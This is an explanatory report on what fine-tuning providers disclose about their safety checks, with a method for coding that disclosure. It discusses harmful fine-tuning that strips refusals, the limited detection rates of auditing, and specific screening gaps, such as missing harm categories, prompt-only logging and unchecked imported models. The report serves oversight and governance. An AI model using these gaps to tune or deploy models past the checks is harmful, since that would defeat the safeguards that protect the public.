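# What fine-tuning providers disclose about their safeguards, and how to compare them

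## How hosted fine-tuning works and what a provider can disclose

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a customer's own examples. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers produced by its original training, and fine-tuning changes those numbers or adds a small set of new ones. Companies use it to make a general model write in a house style, sort documents into their own categories or keep to a fixed output format. Few companies own the necessary hardware, so most buy fine-tuning as a hosted service. The customer sends examples, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer gets a model that behaves differently from the one the provider sells to everyone.

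Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals of harmful requests. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, discusses this risk. Providers can guard against it at several points in a fine-tuning job, but they differ widely in what they tell the public. Some describe specific checks, while others publish rules for customers and say little about how they enforce them. Anyone comparing providers needs to know how a job runs, because a check that is easy for one kind of provider may be nearly impossible for another.

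### Three methods of tuning, and adapters

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts, each paired with the answer the model should give, and training adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. This takes little data. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

Preference fine-tuning trains a model on two answers to each prompt, with one marked as better. According to Together AI's *Preference tuning*, the model learns from the difference between the two, whereas supervised tuning gives it only one answer to copy. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO). OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* documents a DPO setting called beta, which ranges from 0 to 2. A high beta keeps the tuned model close to its previous behaviour, and a low beta favours the new preferences.

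In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or a second model that scores the answers of the model being trained. The customer doesn't have to supply written answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a loop in which the platform samples several answers to each prompt, runs the grader on them, and updates the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The platform repeats this until the data runs out or the customer stops the job.

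What a safety check has to read depends on the fine-tuning method. A supervised file contains the answers the model will learn to give. In a preference file, the customer marks which of two responses is better, and swapping the labels would train the model toward the opposite behavior, so a check has to read the labels as well as the text. In a reinforcement job, much of what the model learns depends on the grader, so a check that reads only the prompts will miss it.

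Any of these methods can update every weight in the model, but most hosted jobs don't. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W of size d × k, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B of size d × r and A of size r × k, where the rank r is small. The tuned model uses W plus a scaled copy of the product BA. With d and k both at 4,096 and r at 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers against 16.8 million in W, or about 0.4%, which is within the 0.1% to 1% range given in Together AI's *LoRA vs. full fine-tuning*. Together AI makes LoRA its default and lets customers attach several adapters to one hosted copy of the base model. A safety test of that base model therefore provides little evidence about the safety of the tuned models that run on it.

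### One job, and the five points where a provider can act

Suppose an insurer wants a model that drafts claims letters. It opens an account, enters payment details and accepts the provider's terms, including an acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may and may not do. The provider can carry out customer vetting at this point, which means establishing who the customer is and perhaps what it wants the model for. The idea has a longer history for firms that rent out computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that such firms should verify customers and enforce rules, as well as secure systems and keep records. It is uncertain how well this carries over to fine-tuning. A fine-tuning customer may submit only ten examples and pay by credit card. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that identity checks on the training side usually concern large, identifiable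 customers who commit to long computing jobs.

The insurer then uploads a file of past letters and starts the job. Data screening, the second control point, means checking those examples for prohibited content before training begins. OpenAI states that its automated screening for reinforcement jobs begins when the customer starts a job, not when the customer uploads the file. A successful upload therefore does not show that the provider has accepted the data.

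Training produces a tuned model and often several checkpoints, which are versions saved earlier in the run. OpenAI keeps the checkpoints from the last three passes through the data, and the customer can use any of them. The provider can then run a post-training evaluation, which tests the tuned model for harmful answers before the customer may deploy it. OpenAI describes one that covers 13 categories of harm and blocks the model if too many answers fail in any category. It also matters whether the provider tests every version the customer can use or only the final one.

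Once the insurer's software starts sending requests to the model, the provider can monitor the model in use through automated or human review of prompts and answers. Enforcement, the fifth control point, means suspending an account, withdrawing a model already in service, or ending the contract. The rejection of a file or newly trained model is better recorded with the check that led to it, because otherwise every provider with a screening step would also get credit for enforcement.

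### Four kinds of provider

A closed-model vendor, of which OpenAI is the standard example, sells access to a model but keeps the weights. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) contrasts OpenAI's tuned models, which customers can use only through OpenAI's interface, with a Together AI adapter that customers can download and run anywhere. The vendor sees the data, holds the tuned model and handles every request to it, so it can act at all five control points for as long as the model exists. Academic work tends to assume this arrangement. For example, *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defences against harmful fine-tuning, assumes that the provider hosts the tuned model and is therefore fully responsible for its safety.

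OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning business. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and it plans to stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the only model OpenAI lists for reinforcement fine-tuning. Models that customers have already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI's documents still describe real controls, but a comparison has to give a date for those controls.

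General cloud providers rent out all kinds of computing and offer other companies' models alongside their own. For example, Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini on Azure (Microsoft, 2026). For a managed job, a cloud provider can operate the same five control points as a closed-model vendor, but both the cloud provider and the model's developer set rules. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes terms that require customers using Anthropic's models to follow Anthropic's usage policy. If a customer instead rents bare machines and runs its own training code, the provider has few controls beyond vetting and enforcement.

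Managed open-weight hosts work with models whose weights anyone can download. Together AI takes the customer's upload, runs the training, and either serves the result on a dedicated endpoint or lets the customer download it. While the work stays on its machines, such a host can do nearly everything a closed-model vendor can. One difference is that Together AI also accepts base models that customers bring from Hugging Face, the public model library, some of which may never have refused anything. A post-training evaluation that looks only for a drop in refusals would not flag those models.

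With a low-level training interface, the customer writes the training loop and the provider supplies the hardware. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, one command takes a batch of data and computes how the weights should change, another applies the change, and others sample from the model or save it. Baseten offers similar commands. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* describes the customer's part as a simple Python loop on a laptop that specifies the data, the loss function and the optimiser settings. The loss function is the formula that turns the model's output into an error to reduce. Because the customer chooses it, the text of a batch alone does not show what the model will learn.

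This arrangement complicates two of the checks, data screening and model testing. Data arrives in batches during training, so screening would have to keep pace with training or delay it. The job may also have no definite end, so a provider that wanted to test the model would have to choose an event to trigger the test, such as the first download request.

| Kind of provider | Customer vetting | Data screening | Post-training evaluation | Monitoring in use | Enforcement |
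|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model vendor | Can operate | Can operate on the whole file | Can operate before deployment | Can operate for the model's whole life | Against the account and the model |
| General cloud, managed job | Can operate | Can operate on the whole file | Can operate before deployment | Can operate while it serves the model | Against the account and the model |
| Managed open-weight host | Can operate | Can operate on the whole file | Can operate before hosting or download | Only while it serves the model | Against the account; against the model only until download |
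| Low-level training interface | Can operate | Batch by batch | Needs a chosen trigger, such as a download request | Only while it serves the model | Against the account; against the model only until download |

Once a customer downloads a model, the provider can no longer see the prompts or switch the model off, though it can still close the customer's account. Ansari makes a related distinction between controls inside a model, which fine-tuning can remove, and controls on the platform around it, which can survive fine-tuning but no longer apply when someone runs open weights elsewhere. Legal duties continue after a download. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* allow customers to download certain weights, and its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* binds anyone who downloads or uses the weights it covers, including modified versions. Such a contract gives the company grounds to act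 on a breach but no way to detect one. A host that permits downloads therefore relies mainly on checks before release.

### The disclosure grid

A disclosure grid records what providers say publicly about these checks. It has one row per provider and one column per control point, and each cell contains one of four codes.

The code "described control" applies when the provider states that it does something at an identifiable point. OpenAI, for example, states that reinforcement training sets must pass an automated screening process. "Reserved right" applies when the provider says only that it may do something. Thinking Machines Lab keeps the "right (but not the obligation) to monitor" what customers do, which is consistent with reviewing every job or none. "Customer duty" applies when the text makes the customer responsible, as Thinking Machines Lab's terms do for all the datasets a customer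 uploads. "Silence" means that the documents searched contain nothing on the point.

More than one code often fits a cell. The cell then gets the code that is most informative about the provider's own conduct, so a described control ranks above a reserved right, which ranks above a customer duty. For example, the terms from Thinking Machines Lab make customers responsible for their training data and also reserve a right to review it, since the definition of customer content includes datasets. Based on those terms alone, the data-screening cell would be coded "reserved right".

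Silence is the easiest code to misread, because a provider may describe a safeguard in another document or in a private contract. OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning guide explains how the finished model is evaluated but does not mention screening the training data. Someone who read only that guide would code silence and might tell a client that OpenAI does not screen. However, OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning guide does describe screening, in a passage about how much data a customer needs. That passage covers reinforcement jobs, so it does not settle whether OpenAI screens data for supervised ones. Contracts can also contain terms that the public never sees. Under Thinking Machines Lab's public terms, a separate enterprise agreement prevails wherever the two conflict. A cell coded "silence" therefore needs a list of the documents searched and the date of the search. It still tells a buyer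 that there is no public statement to hold the provider to.

A described control can also mislead, because a check may exist and still miss most of what it is meant to catch. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, 2025) tested an AI agent that inspects a fine-tuning job using the training data and the model before and after tuning. In more than 1,400 audits, covering eight kinds of attack and five harmless tuned models, the best set-up caught 56.2% of the adversarial jobs at a false positive rate of 1%. Basic content moderation of the dataset detects none of these attacks, yet a provider that relied on it could describe its screening accurately and in detail, and so earn the top code. The experiment tested a research prototype, so it gives no detection rate for any commercial service.

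Ansari likewise separates whether the technology is available from whether it is adequate when rating twenty ways of governing AI models in use. Fifteen rest on technology already in commercial production, but none rates as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one author's judgement (a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five), but the separation is sound. The grid needs it too, because its codes measure disclosure and evidence about performance has to come from elsewhere.

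### Coding an invented provider

Larkfield is an imaginary company that hosts open-weight models as a managed service. Its public documents are its terms of service, an acceptable-use policy and a developer guide, and a reader has searched all three on the same day.

| Control point | What Larkfield's documents contain | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Customer vetting | "We verify a phone number and a payment card before activating an account." | Described control |
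| Data screening | "You must ensure that training data complies with our policy." The guide adds that Larkfield checks each file for formatting errors. | Customer duty |
| Post-training evaluation | "We recommend measuring accuracy on held-out examples." | Silence |
| Monitoring in use | "We may review inputs and outputs to investigate suspected abuse." | Reserved right |
| Enforcement | "We may suspend accounts that breach this policy." | Reserved right |

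Two of these cells are easy to miscode. The formatting check runs on every file before training, but it is not data screening, because it looks for broken syntax and would pass a well-formatted file of harmful answers. Similarly, the advice about accuracy concerns whether the tuned model does its job rather than whether it is harmful, and because it is only advice, it is not a customer duty either.

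The vetting cell has the highest code in the row, but it should have a note because a phone number and a card identify someone who can pay without showing what they want the model for. The monitoring cell also needs a note, because Larkfield lets customers download their adapters, and its right to review inputs and outputs covers only the models they leave on its servers.

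## What OpenAI and Microsoft document

OpenAI and Microsoft both test a customer's fine-tuned model before the customer can deploy it, and each publishes an outline of its test. Microsoft also lets customers fine-tune several OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud platform, so a buyer can sometimes compare the two companies' safeguards for the same base model.

### OpenAI's test of the finished model

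The 13 categories in OpenAI's post-training evaluation are advice, harassment/threatening, hate, hate/threatening, highly-sensitive, illicit, propaganda, self-harm/instructions, self-harm/intent, sensitive, sexual, sexual/minors and violence. OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category in advance and blocks a model that fails any of them.

The customer then gets a message in the fine-tuning job that lists the failed categories. In the job's event log, `moderation_checks` events record the result for each category and any enforcement. Customers can fetch these events through OpenAI's programming interface (API), adjust their training data and try again. For examples of acceptable behaviour, OpenAI links to the May 2024 edition of its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave.

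Nine of the 13 definitions describe the content they cover. For example, OpenAI says "illicit" covers advice on committing illicit acts, such as "how to shoplift". The other four are close to circular. OpenAI defines "advice" as advice or guidance that violates its policies, and it defines propaganda, sensitive data and highly sensitive data in much the same way. The insurer's claims model from the earlier example routinely gives advice, and the insurer could not tell from this definition which advice would violate OpenAI's policies.

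OpenAI's guides to supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning don't give the threshold values, the number of test prompts or the prompts themselves. OpenAI also doesn't say there what grader decides that an answer has failed, how often that grader is wrong, whether the thresholds differ between base models, or what share of tuned models fail.

The number of prompts affects how often a model within the limit is blocked by chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider runs 100 prompts in a category and blocks any model with more than five failures. A model with a true failure rate of 3%, below the 5% limit, would still fail about 8% of tests. With 1,000 prompts and the same 5% limit, it would fail fewer than one test in a thousand. Chance failures also become more common with more categories. If a harmless model had an independent 1% chance of failing each of 13 categories, it would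 have about a 12% chance of failing at least one.

When a customer pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job, OpenAI puts the resulting snapshot through its normal safety screening before the customer can use it. OpenAI does not say whether each checkpoint it saves automatically also has to pass its own test. It states only that it assesses "the resulting model" once the job is complete.

### OpenAI's screening of training data

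OpenAI's official statement on data screening is a short passage in its reinforcement fine-tuning guide. It covers training and test sets, but not the grader. Once a file has passed screening, the customer can reuse it without delay. The passage does not list prohibited content or specify a limit on how many bad examples a file may contain.

For other kinds of job, the evidence is an error message that a customer copied into *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, after jobs on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models failed. According to the message, OpenAI's moderation system had blocked the file for containing "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or for attempting to create outputs that violate them. OpenAI offers reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini, so it must have screened supervised or preference files too, at least when the customer ran these jobs.

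The phrase "too many" in the error message suggests that a file can contain a few bad examples and still pass, and the second reason suggests that OpenAI considers what the file as a whole would teach. Both are guesses from one sentence, which OpenAI can reword or withdraw at any time. The reinforcement guide is a better basis for a grid entry because it is a public statement about a regular step.

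### Microsoft's two checks

Microsoft introduced its checks on 21 May 2024 with the public preview of GPT-4 fine-tuning. AliciaFrame (2024), a Microsoft employee, wrote in *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* that Microsoft added the checks because customers worried that tuning would accidentally remove a model's built-in protections, and because Microsoft wanted to stop people from removing those protections on purpose.

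Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* gives the fullest description. While importing the customer's data before training, Microsoft automatically evaluates it for four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails and the customer learns which category caused the failure.

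After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and looks for harmful answers in the same four categories. Microsoft says it also uses this approach for base models. If harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate, Microsoft blocks deployment and again tells the customer which categories of harm it found. It does not publish the severity level, the acceptable rate, or the number and length of the conversations.

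Microsoft has a related product for customers who want to test their own applications. It uses one GPT-4o model to attack the application and a second to label the answers by risk, from very low to high. The simulation in the fine-tuning check may work similarly, since the check uses "Azure's built-in risk and safety metrics", but Microsoft doesn't state that the two are the same.

OpenAI's list is longer and includes some topics that Microsoft's category names don't cover. The table matches categories by name, but the matches are approximate because each company defines its own categories.

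| OpenAI's categories | Nearest Microsoft category |
|---|---|
| Hate, hate/threatening, harassment/threatening | Hate and fairness |
| Self-harm/instructions, self-harm/intent | Self-harm |
| Sexual, sexual/minors | Sexual |
| Violence | Violence |
| Illicit | None by name |
| Advice, propaganda, sensitive, highly-sensitive | None by name |

The absence of "illicit" from Microsoft's four categories is the most important gap for a buyer worried about misuse. A model tuned to write convincing fraudulent invoices might produce nothing violent, sexual, hateful or related to self-harm. Microsoft may catch such a model some other way, but the category names give no reason to expect that.

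Customers cannot change the thresholds. Microsoft also keeps them separate from the content filters a customer may have configured for a deployed model, so a customer with permission to loosen those filters is still subject to the same fine-tuning checks.

Microsoft's privacy terms limit what anyone can learn from the evaluations afterwards. Each customer's evaluations run in a private workspace in the same geography as their Azure resource. Microsoft does not store training data for the evaluations and keeps only the final verdict, deployable or not deployable. This protects confidential data, but if the verdict really is all Microsoft keeps, it would struggle to reconstruct why a model failed a year earlier or to publish failure rates by category.

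Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails the data check, or for training a model that fails the later check. That was a meaningful concession at the launch price of $102 an hour for GPT-4 training, which AliciaFrame listed in the same post. OpenAI does not bill for the time its safety evaluations take in a reinforcement job, but its billing notes in that guide contain no promise to refund the training time if the model then fails.

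Microsoft's detailed description is old, is labeled "preview" and covers only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. In a newer transparency note, which discusses models as recent as GPT-5.4, Microsoft repeats that it evaluates both training data and outputs against thresholds that customers cannot change. That passage does not limit the thresholds to those three models, and it omits the four harm categories, the simulated conversation, the private workspace and the no-charge rule. Anyone comparing providers should therefore attribute those details to the preview document and ask Microsoft whether they still apply.

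According to Microsoft's current tuning guide, if a customer pauses a job, Microsoft creates a deployable checkpoint only after the safety evaluations are complete. Customers can pause jobs only for OpenAI models. They can also use the same platform, Microsoft Foundry, to tune open-weight models such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen-32B, which Microsoft listed as public previews in 2026. Microsoft's statements about Azure OpenAI models don't establish that it checks the open-weight models in the same way.

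### What rejected customers report

Customers of both companies have complained on public forums about rejections they could not explain. These complaints are weak evidence because people whose jobs succeed have little reason to post, outsiders can't inspect the datasets, and customers are not neutral judges of their own data. The complaints can't establish how often jobs are wrongly rejected, but some include error messages and logs with details missing from the official documentation.

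*OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes a GPT-4o fine-tuning job that Azure rejected for violence. Cohen ran the data through OpenAI's moderation API, a public service that flags harmful text, and removed the conversations it flagged. Azure rejected the remaining data for the same reason, without identifying the lines responsible. The second rejection may have been a mistake, but the data included scenes from films and television, which may well have been violent. Cohen's script also defines a strict threshold of 0.001 but never uses it, so it removed only text that the API flagged at its default settings.

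*RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a stronger case. Ayala's organisation had approval to modify its content filters, but its fine-tuning job failed because of violent material in the validation file, which holds the examples a customer sets aside to measure progress. The error message showed 70 beside "violence", apparently a count of lines. Ayala wrote that the flagged examples were essential to a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. If the classifier was meant to recognise violent text, it would have needed violent examples. The check seems to have worked as Microsoft describes it, but it still prevented a legitimate customer from training the model.

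The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* also tried OpenAI's public moderation model on the file and reported that it flagged nothing at a threshold of 0.001. Passing that model therefore did not guarantee passing the file screening. The same file had trained on GPT-3.5 without trouble, which suggests that OpenAI's screening is stricter for newer models or that its rules changed between the two jobs.

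The best evidence of an unannounced change is the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*. A customer fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini repeated a job with the same dataset, random seed and settings that had previously produced a passing model, and the new model failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again" and that customers might need to wait a day or two before retrying rejected jobs. The thread doesn't show what had gone wrong or whether the person replying worked for OpenAI. The reported update makes chance a less likely explanation, although a model close to a threshold could pass once and fail later.

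Some jobs may fail for reasons unrelated to safety. *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* includes a log from a supervised job on GPT-4.1 mini. After 47 minutes of training, OpenAI's system created the new model and began evaluating it in the same second. An evaluation called `refusals_v3` then hit an internal error and had problems again on two retries, and the job failed. Several other customers reported the same problem with unrelated datasets.

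That log contains information that OpenAI's guides omit. `refusals_v3` is not one of the 13 published categories, and its name suggests that it tests whether the model still refuses requests and that it had at least two earlier versions. The job also failed when the evaluation could not finish. Failing the job is the cautious choice for a safety check, but anyone counting failed jobs would have to separate these errors from real rejections.

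### OpenAI's wind-down and the models that outlast it

OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026. On 2 July 2026, it also stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The date for ending all new jobs is 6 January 2027.

Many tuned models will stop working on 14 January 2027, eight days after the cut-off, because OpenAI will shut down the models they are based on: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 in the first week of January will therefore be able to use the tuned model for little more than a week.

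The status of the other tunable models is less clear. GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI lists for supervised tuning, is not among the upcoming shutdowns in an edition of the deprecation page with notices dated up to 10 November 2026. Neither is o4-mini, whose earlier shutdown date was 23 October. A missing entry could mean that OpenAI has already retired the model or that it has not announced a date. Customers can check the optional `shutdown_date` field in the API's list of models. OpenAI also says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but does not say whether this includes tuned models.

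The closure also affects customers' own testing. OpenAI tells customers to evaluate tuned models themselves because its 13 categories may not cover their use, and its guides direct them to its Evals product to measure results. OpenAI scheduled the Evals dashboard and API to shut down on 30 November 2026, more than a month before the last fine-tuning jobs, and recommends moving to a tool called Promptfoo.

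Microsoft, by contrast, was still expanding reinforcement tuning in April 2026, with o4-mini training available from more than 13 Azure regions. It advertised itself as the only provider of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini tuning from that month, and gave 31 March 2027 as the retirement date for tuned GPT-4o deployments, about eleven weeks after OpenAI's. A buyer who wants to keep tuning an OpenAI model may therefore end up on Azure, where Microsoft's checks apply in place of OpenAI's.

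### Both rows of the grid

The OpenAI row below is based on its supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning guides and its deprecation page. The Microsoft row, which covers only OpenAI models on Azure, is based on the preview document, the transparency note and the tuning guide.

| Provider | Customer vetting | Data screening | Post-training evaluation | Monitoring in use | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
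| OpenAI | Silence | Described control | Described control | Silence | Silence |
| Microsoft | Described control | Described control | Described control | Described control | Customer duty |

The three cells that record no disclosure from OpenAI are based on these documents alone. Its error messages refer to separate usage policies, and searching those and its terms of service could well change the monitoring and enforcement cells. The restrictions of May and July 2026 depend on whether an organisation had used the service before. They are not customer vetting, because they involve no check on who the organisation is or what it wants. OpenAI's data-screening cell needs a note that the official statement covers reinforcement jobs and that the evidence for other jobs is an error message. The cells for both controls that OpenAI describes also need an end date of 6 January 2027.

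Microsoft's vetting code is based on a brief reference in the note, which encourages customers to use the models in applications "as approved in their Limited Access registration form". This implies that Microsoft reviews intended uses, but the note doesn't explain what the review involves. The monitoring code is better supported, because Microsoft describes abuse detection models and content guardrails as part of the service. That cell still needs a qualification because an organisation like Ayala's can get approval to change its filters.

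Microsoft requires customers to follow a code of conduct, whose prohibitions also apply to tuned models, but its documents don't describe the consequences for a customer who breaks it. Microsoft deletes any tuned deployment that goes unused for 15 days. This is routine cleanup and doesn't count as enforcement, particularly as the customer keeps the underlying model and can deploy it again.

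## What Google and Amazon document, and how clouds divide responsibility

Google and Amazon also let cloud customers fine-tune closed models, but neither publishes an outline of its safety tests comparable to OpenAI's or Microsoft's. Google's tuning guides do not describe any check for harmful training data or any safety test of the finished model. Amazon runs automated tests on at least some jobs, but the only public evidence is an error message and a sentence about billing.

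### Google's tuning guides

Google offers Gemini tuning through Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. As of November 2026, Google Cloud's overview covers supervised, preference and reinforcement tuning. Its advice on data concerns usefulness, recommending examples that have good labels and resemble the prompts the model will receive in production. Google Cloud's December 2025 guide to supervised tuning limits training data to 1 GB and 10 million text-only examples but sets no limit on harmful content.

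In Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer chooses a base model, points to a training file, starts the job and waits for the status "Succeeded". The customer can then try the model in a chat window. Google can also evaluate the model automatically after training, but this is optional and the customer chooses what to measure. Google's sample code measures fluency. A customer could probably write a metric for harmful answers, but the steps don't make deployment depend on the score. The same sample returns a separate endpoint, the address to which software sends requests, for each checkpoint, so customers can use earlier versions of the model as well as the final one.

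For reinforcement tuning, Google calls the graders reward functions. The customer can combine up to 16, which can compare answers with a reference text, have a Gemini model judge them, run the customer's own Python code, or send them to a web service the customer has written. With a web service, the tuning system receives a score but not necessarily the rule that produced it. According to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, Google deploys a model from the last checkpoint to the customer's project after a successful job. Google describes no safety test that a job must pass, though "successful" could conceivably include one.

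Customers can also fine-tune a model that has already been tuned. A check that compared each model only with the one it was tuned from could therefore pass a series of small changes that add up to a large one.

Google's *Safety tuning*, a developer guide that was online in 2024, warns that later fine-tuning "can inadvertently cause safety regressions". This warning makes the gap in the Gemini guides more noticeable, although Google may run checks that it doesn't describe.

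### Filters and monitoring around a Gemini model

Google says much more about controls on models in use. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information, and adjustable ones for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. The adjustable filters score each answer on the likelihood and severity of harm, and the customer decides what level to block. All these filters run outside the model, so fine-tuning can't remove them.

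However, customers can turn the adjustable filters off, and they are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Google's instructions for calling the API directly still list a medium threshold as the default. A customer who wants the filters should set a level explicitly rather than rely on either stated default.

The default matters more for a tuned model than for a standard one. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes the default protection as Gemini's own trained behaviour plus the fixed filters, and Google recommends it for work "where no malicious input is expected". If fine-tuning weakens that behaviour, a customer who leaves the settings alone could be relying mostly on the fixed filters, which would do little to block instructions for fraud, for example. Google's safety overview doesn't mention tuned models.

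According to Google Cloud's November 2026 account, Google also uses automated classifiers to look for violations of its policies. If they flag something that needs investigation, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and employees may read them and contact the customer. Google may suspend or terminate access if the customer doesn't fix the problem, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening. One of those policies, the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, forbids content that helps people get around safety filters, for example by "manipulating the model to contravene our policies". That clause doesn't mention fine-tuning, but it might well cover tuning a model to stop it refusing requests.

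Google describes logging prompts but not answers for most Gemini models. This is a weakness if a model has been harmfully fine-tuned, because an ordinary prompt may draw a harmful answer that the log would not contain. Google does log answers from some outside models that it considers more capable, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract from the standard online terms, are exempt from the usual prompt logging by default. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* also offered other customers a form to request an exemption, but the November version does not.

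### Amazon Bedrock's tests on tuning jobs

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to Amazon's Nova models and other developers' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues*, a list of errors that customers may encounter, contains the clearest evidence that AWS screens training data. One error appears when automated tests flag a fine-tuning job for including materials that may conflict with Anthropic's licence terms. AWS tells the customer to make sure the training dataset is consistent with Anthropic's usage policies, and to contact support if the error persists. This is stronger evidence than the OpenAI error message that a customer copied into a forum, because AWS published this one itself and explained how to respond.

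AWS also warned in the June 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it might charge customers for failed fine-tuning jobs if its automated tests detected "model responses" inconsistent with a third-party developer's licence terms and policies. The error message concerns materials in the job, whereas this warning concerns a model's answers. Read literally, the two statements mean that AWS screens the data and also tests the tuned model, but AWS could be describing a single test in two ways.

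Neither statement includes harm categories, a threshold, the number of test prompts or an error rate. AWS's *Monitor your model customization job* (2026) lists the stages of a job as validation, data processing and training, with no separate safety evaluation. After a job, customers receive training metrics and can run their own evaluation. According to AWS's *Analyze the results of a model customization job*, they also get a list of rejected prompts with reasons, but only for distillation, which trains one model on another's answers.

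A customer whose job fails because of Anthropic's terms may therefore learn very little about why, and may still have to pay for the job. Microsoft names the harm category and waives the charge.

Bedrock customers can also import a model they tuned elsewhere. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* describes this feature, Custom Model Import, and strongly recommends the Safetensors file format, which cannot carry executable code. This format protects against malware in the file but does not affect the model's answers. Tests attached to Bedrock's own tuning jobs would not catch a harmful model imported this way.

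### Claude 3 Haiku and Nova

The Anthropic error makes sense because AWS has offered fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. AWS first worked with selected customers in early 2024, using its own team of experts, and later opened tuning to customers through the Bedrock console. AWS calls the tests "our automated tests", but they apply Anthropic's rules. The June abuse-detection text also allowed AWS to share classifier metrics with outside developers, but not customers' prompts or answers. Anthropic could therefore learn that a pattern of abuse existed without seeing the conversations.

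It is unclear whether AWS still accepts new Claude 3 Haiku tuning jobs. Its troubleshooting guide still listed the error in August 2026, but companies often leave old errors in their documentation, so this is weak evidence. A buyer should ask AWS whether it still accepts these jobs and whether the tests would apply to any newer Claude model.

The tests against third-party terms don't obviously extend to Nova, since Amazon is the developer. But AWS said in June that its abuse classifiers might cover both its own models and other developers', including models tuned on Bedrock. *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes similar monitoring for customised Nova models running on SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning platform. AWS may ask customers about their use and suspend those who don't respond or comply. The document's billing warning refers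 to a failed "inference job", meaning one that produces answers from a model, so it is evidence of a check on use but doesn't establish that AWS tests a Nova model before deployment.

### A Bedrock document that changed

An unofficial August 2024 copy of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that classifiers may run on Amazon's Titan models and on third-party models. The June 2026 version adds, in the same passage, that this may include fine-tuned models. AWS evidently added the sentence between those dates, but that doesn't show that it began monitoring fine-tuned models then.

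The October 2026 version for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud contains neither that sentence nor the warning about failed fine-tuning jobs. AWS instead explains how long it keeps traffic to particular models and when people may review it. For example, AWS may have humans review flagged traffic to Claude Fable 5, whereas in the June version it promised that no human would review any inputs or outputs.

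AWS warns that services and capabilities may differ in the Sovereign Cloud, so the missing sentences could reflect a regional difference. But there are also signs of a wider rewrite. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a change to the AWS Service Terms on 1 June 2026 that allowed inputs and outputs to be stored for up to 30 days for abuse detection. Later that month, documentation on the main AWS site described a mode in which AWS staff review content because some model developers require it. Both are more consistent with the October text than with the earlier promise of no human review.

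AWS may still be testing tuned models, because a rewrite of the documentation can drop a sentence while the test continues. Only a current version from the main site could show whether the sentence is gone there too. The post-training evaluation code in the grid therefore needs the June date. The data-screening code is safer because AWS's list of errors independently supports it.

### Shared responsibility for a customised model

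Cloud companies divide security work with customers under what they call "shared responsibility". The provider typically protects the data centres, machines and underlying service, while the customer handles its own data, access permissions and applications. For AI services, the customer is usually also responsible for what the model produces. In the October text, AWS makes customers responsible for the data they put into Bedrock and the content they generate with it.

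AWS's guidance on customisation lists many tasks for customers, such as encrypting training files, limiting who can start a job and using a tool called Macie to find sensitive data. In a separate discussion of refusals, AWS names three layers of protection: the developer's safety training, the developer's usage policy and Bedrock's platform protections. Fine-tuning can weaken the safety training, and a usage policy doesn't block anything by itself. A customised model may therefore depend heavily on the platform protections, which AWS elsewhere says Bedrock "might" implement.

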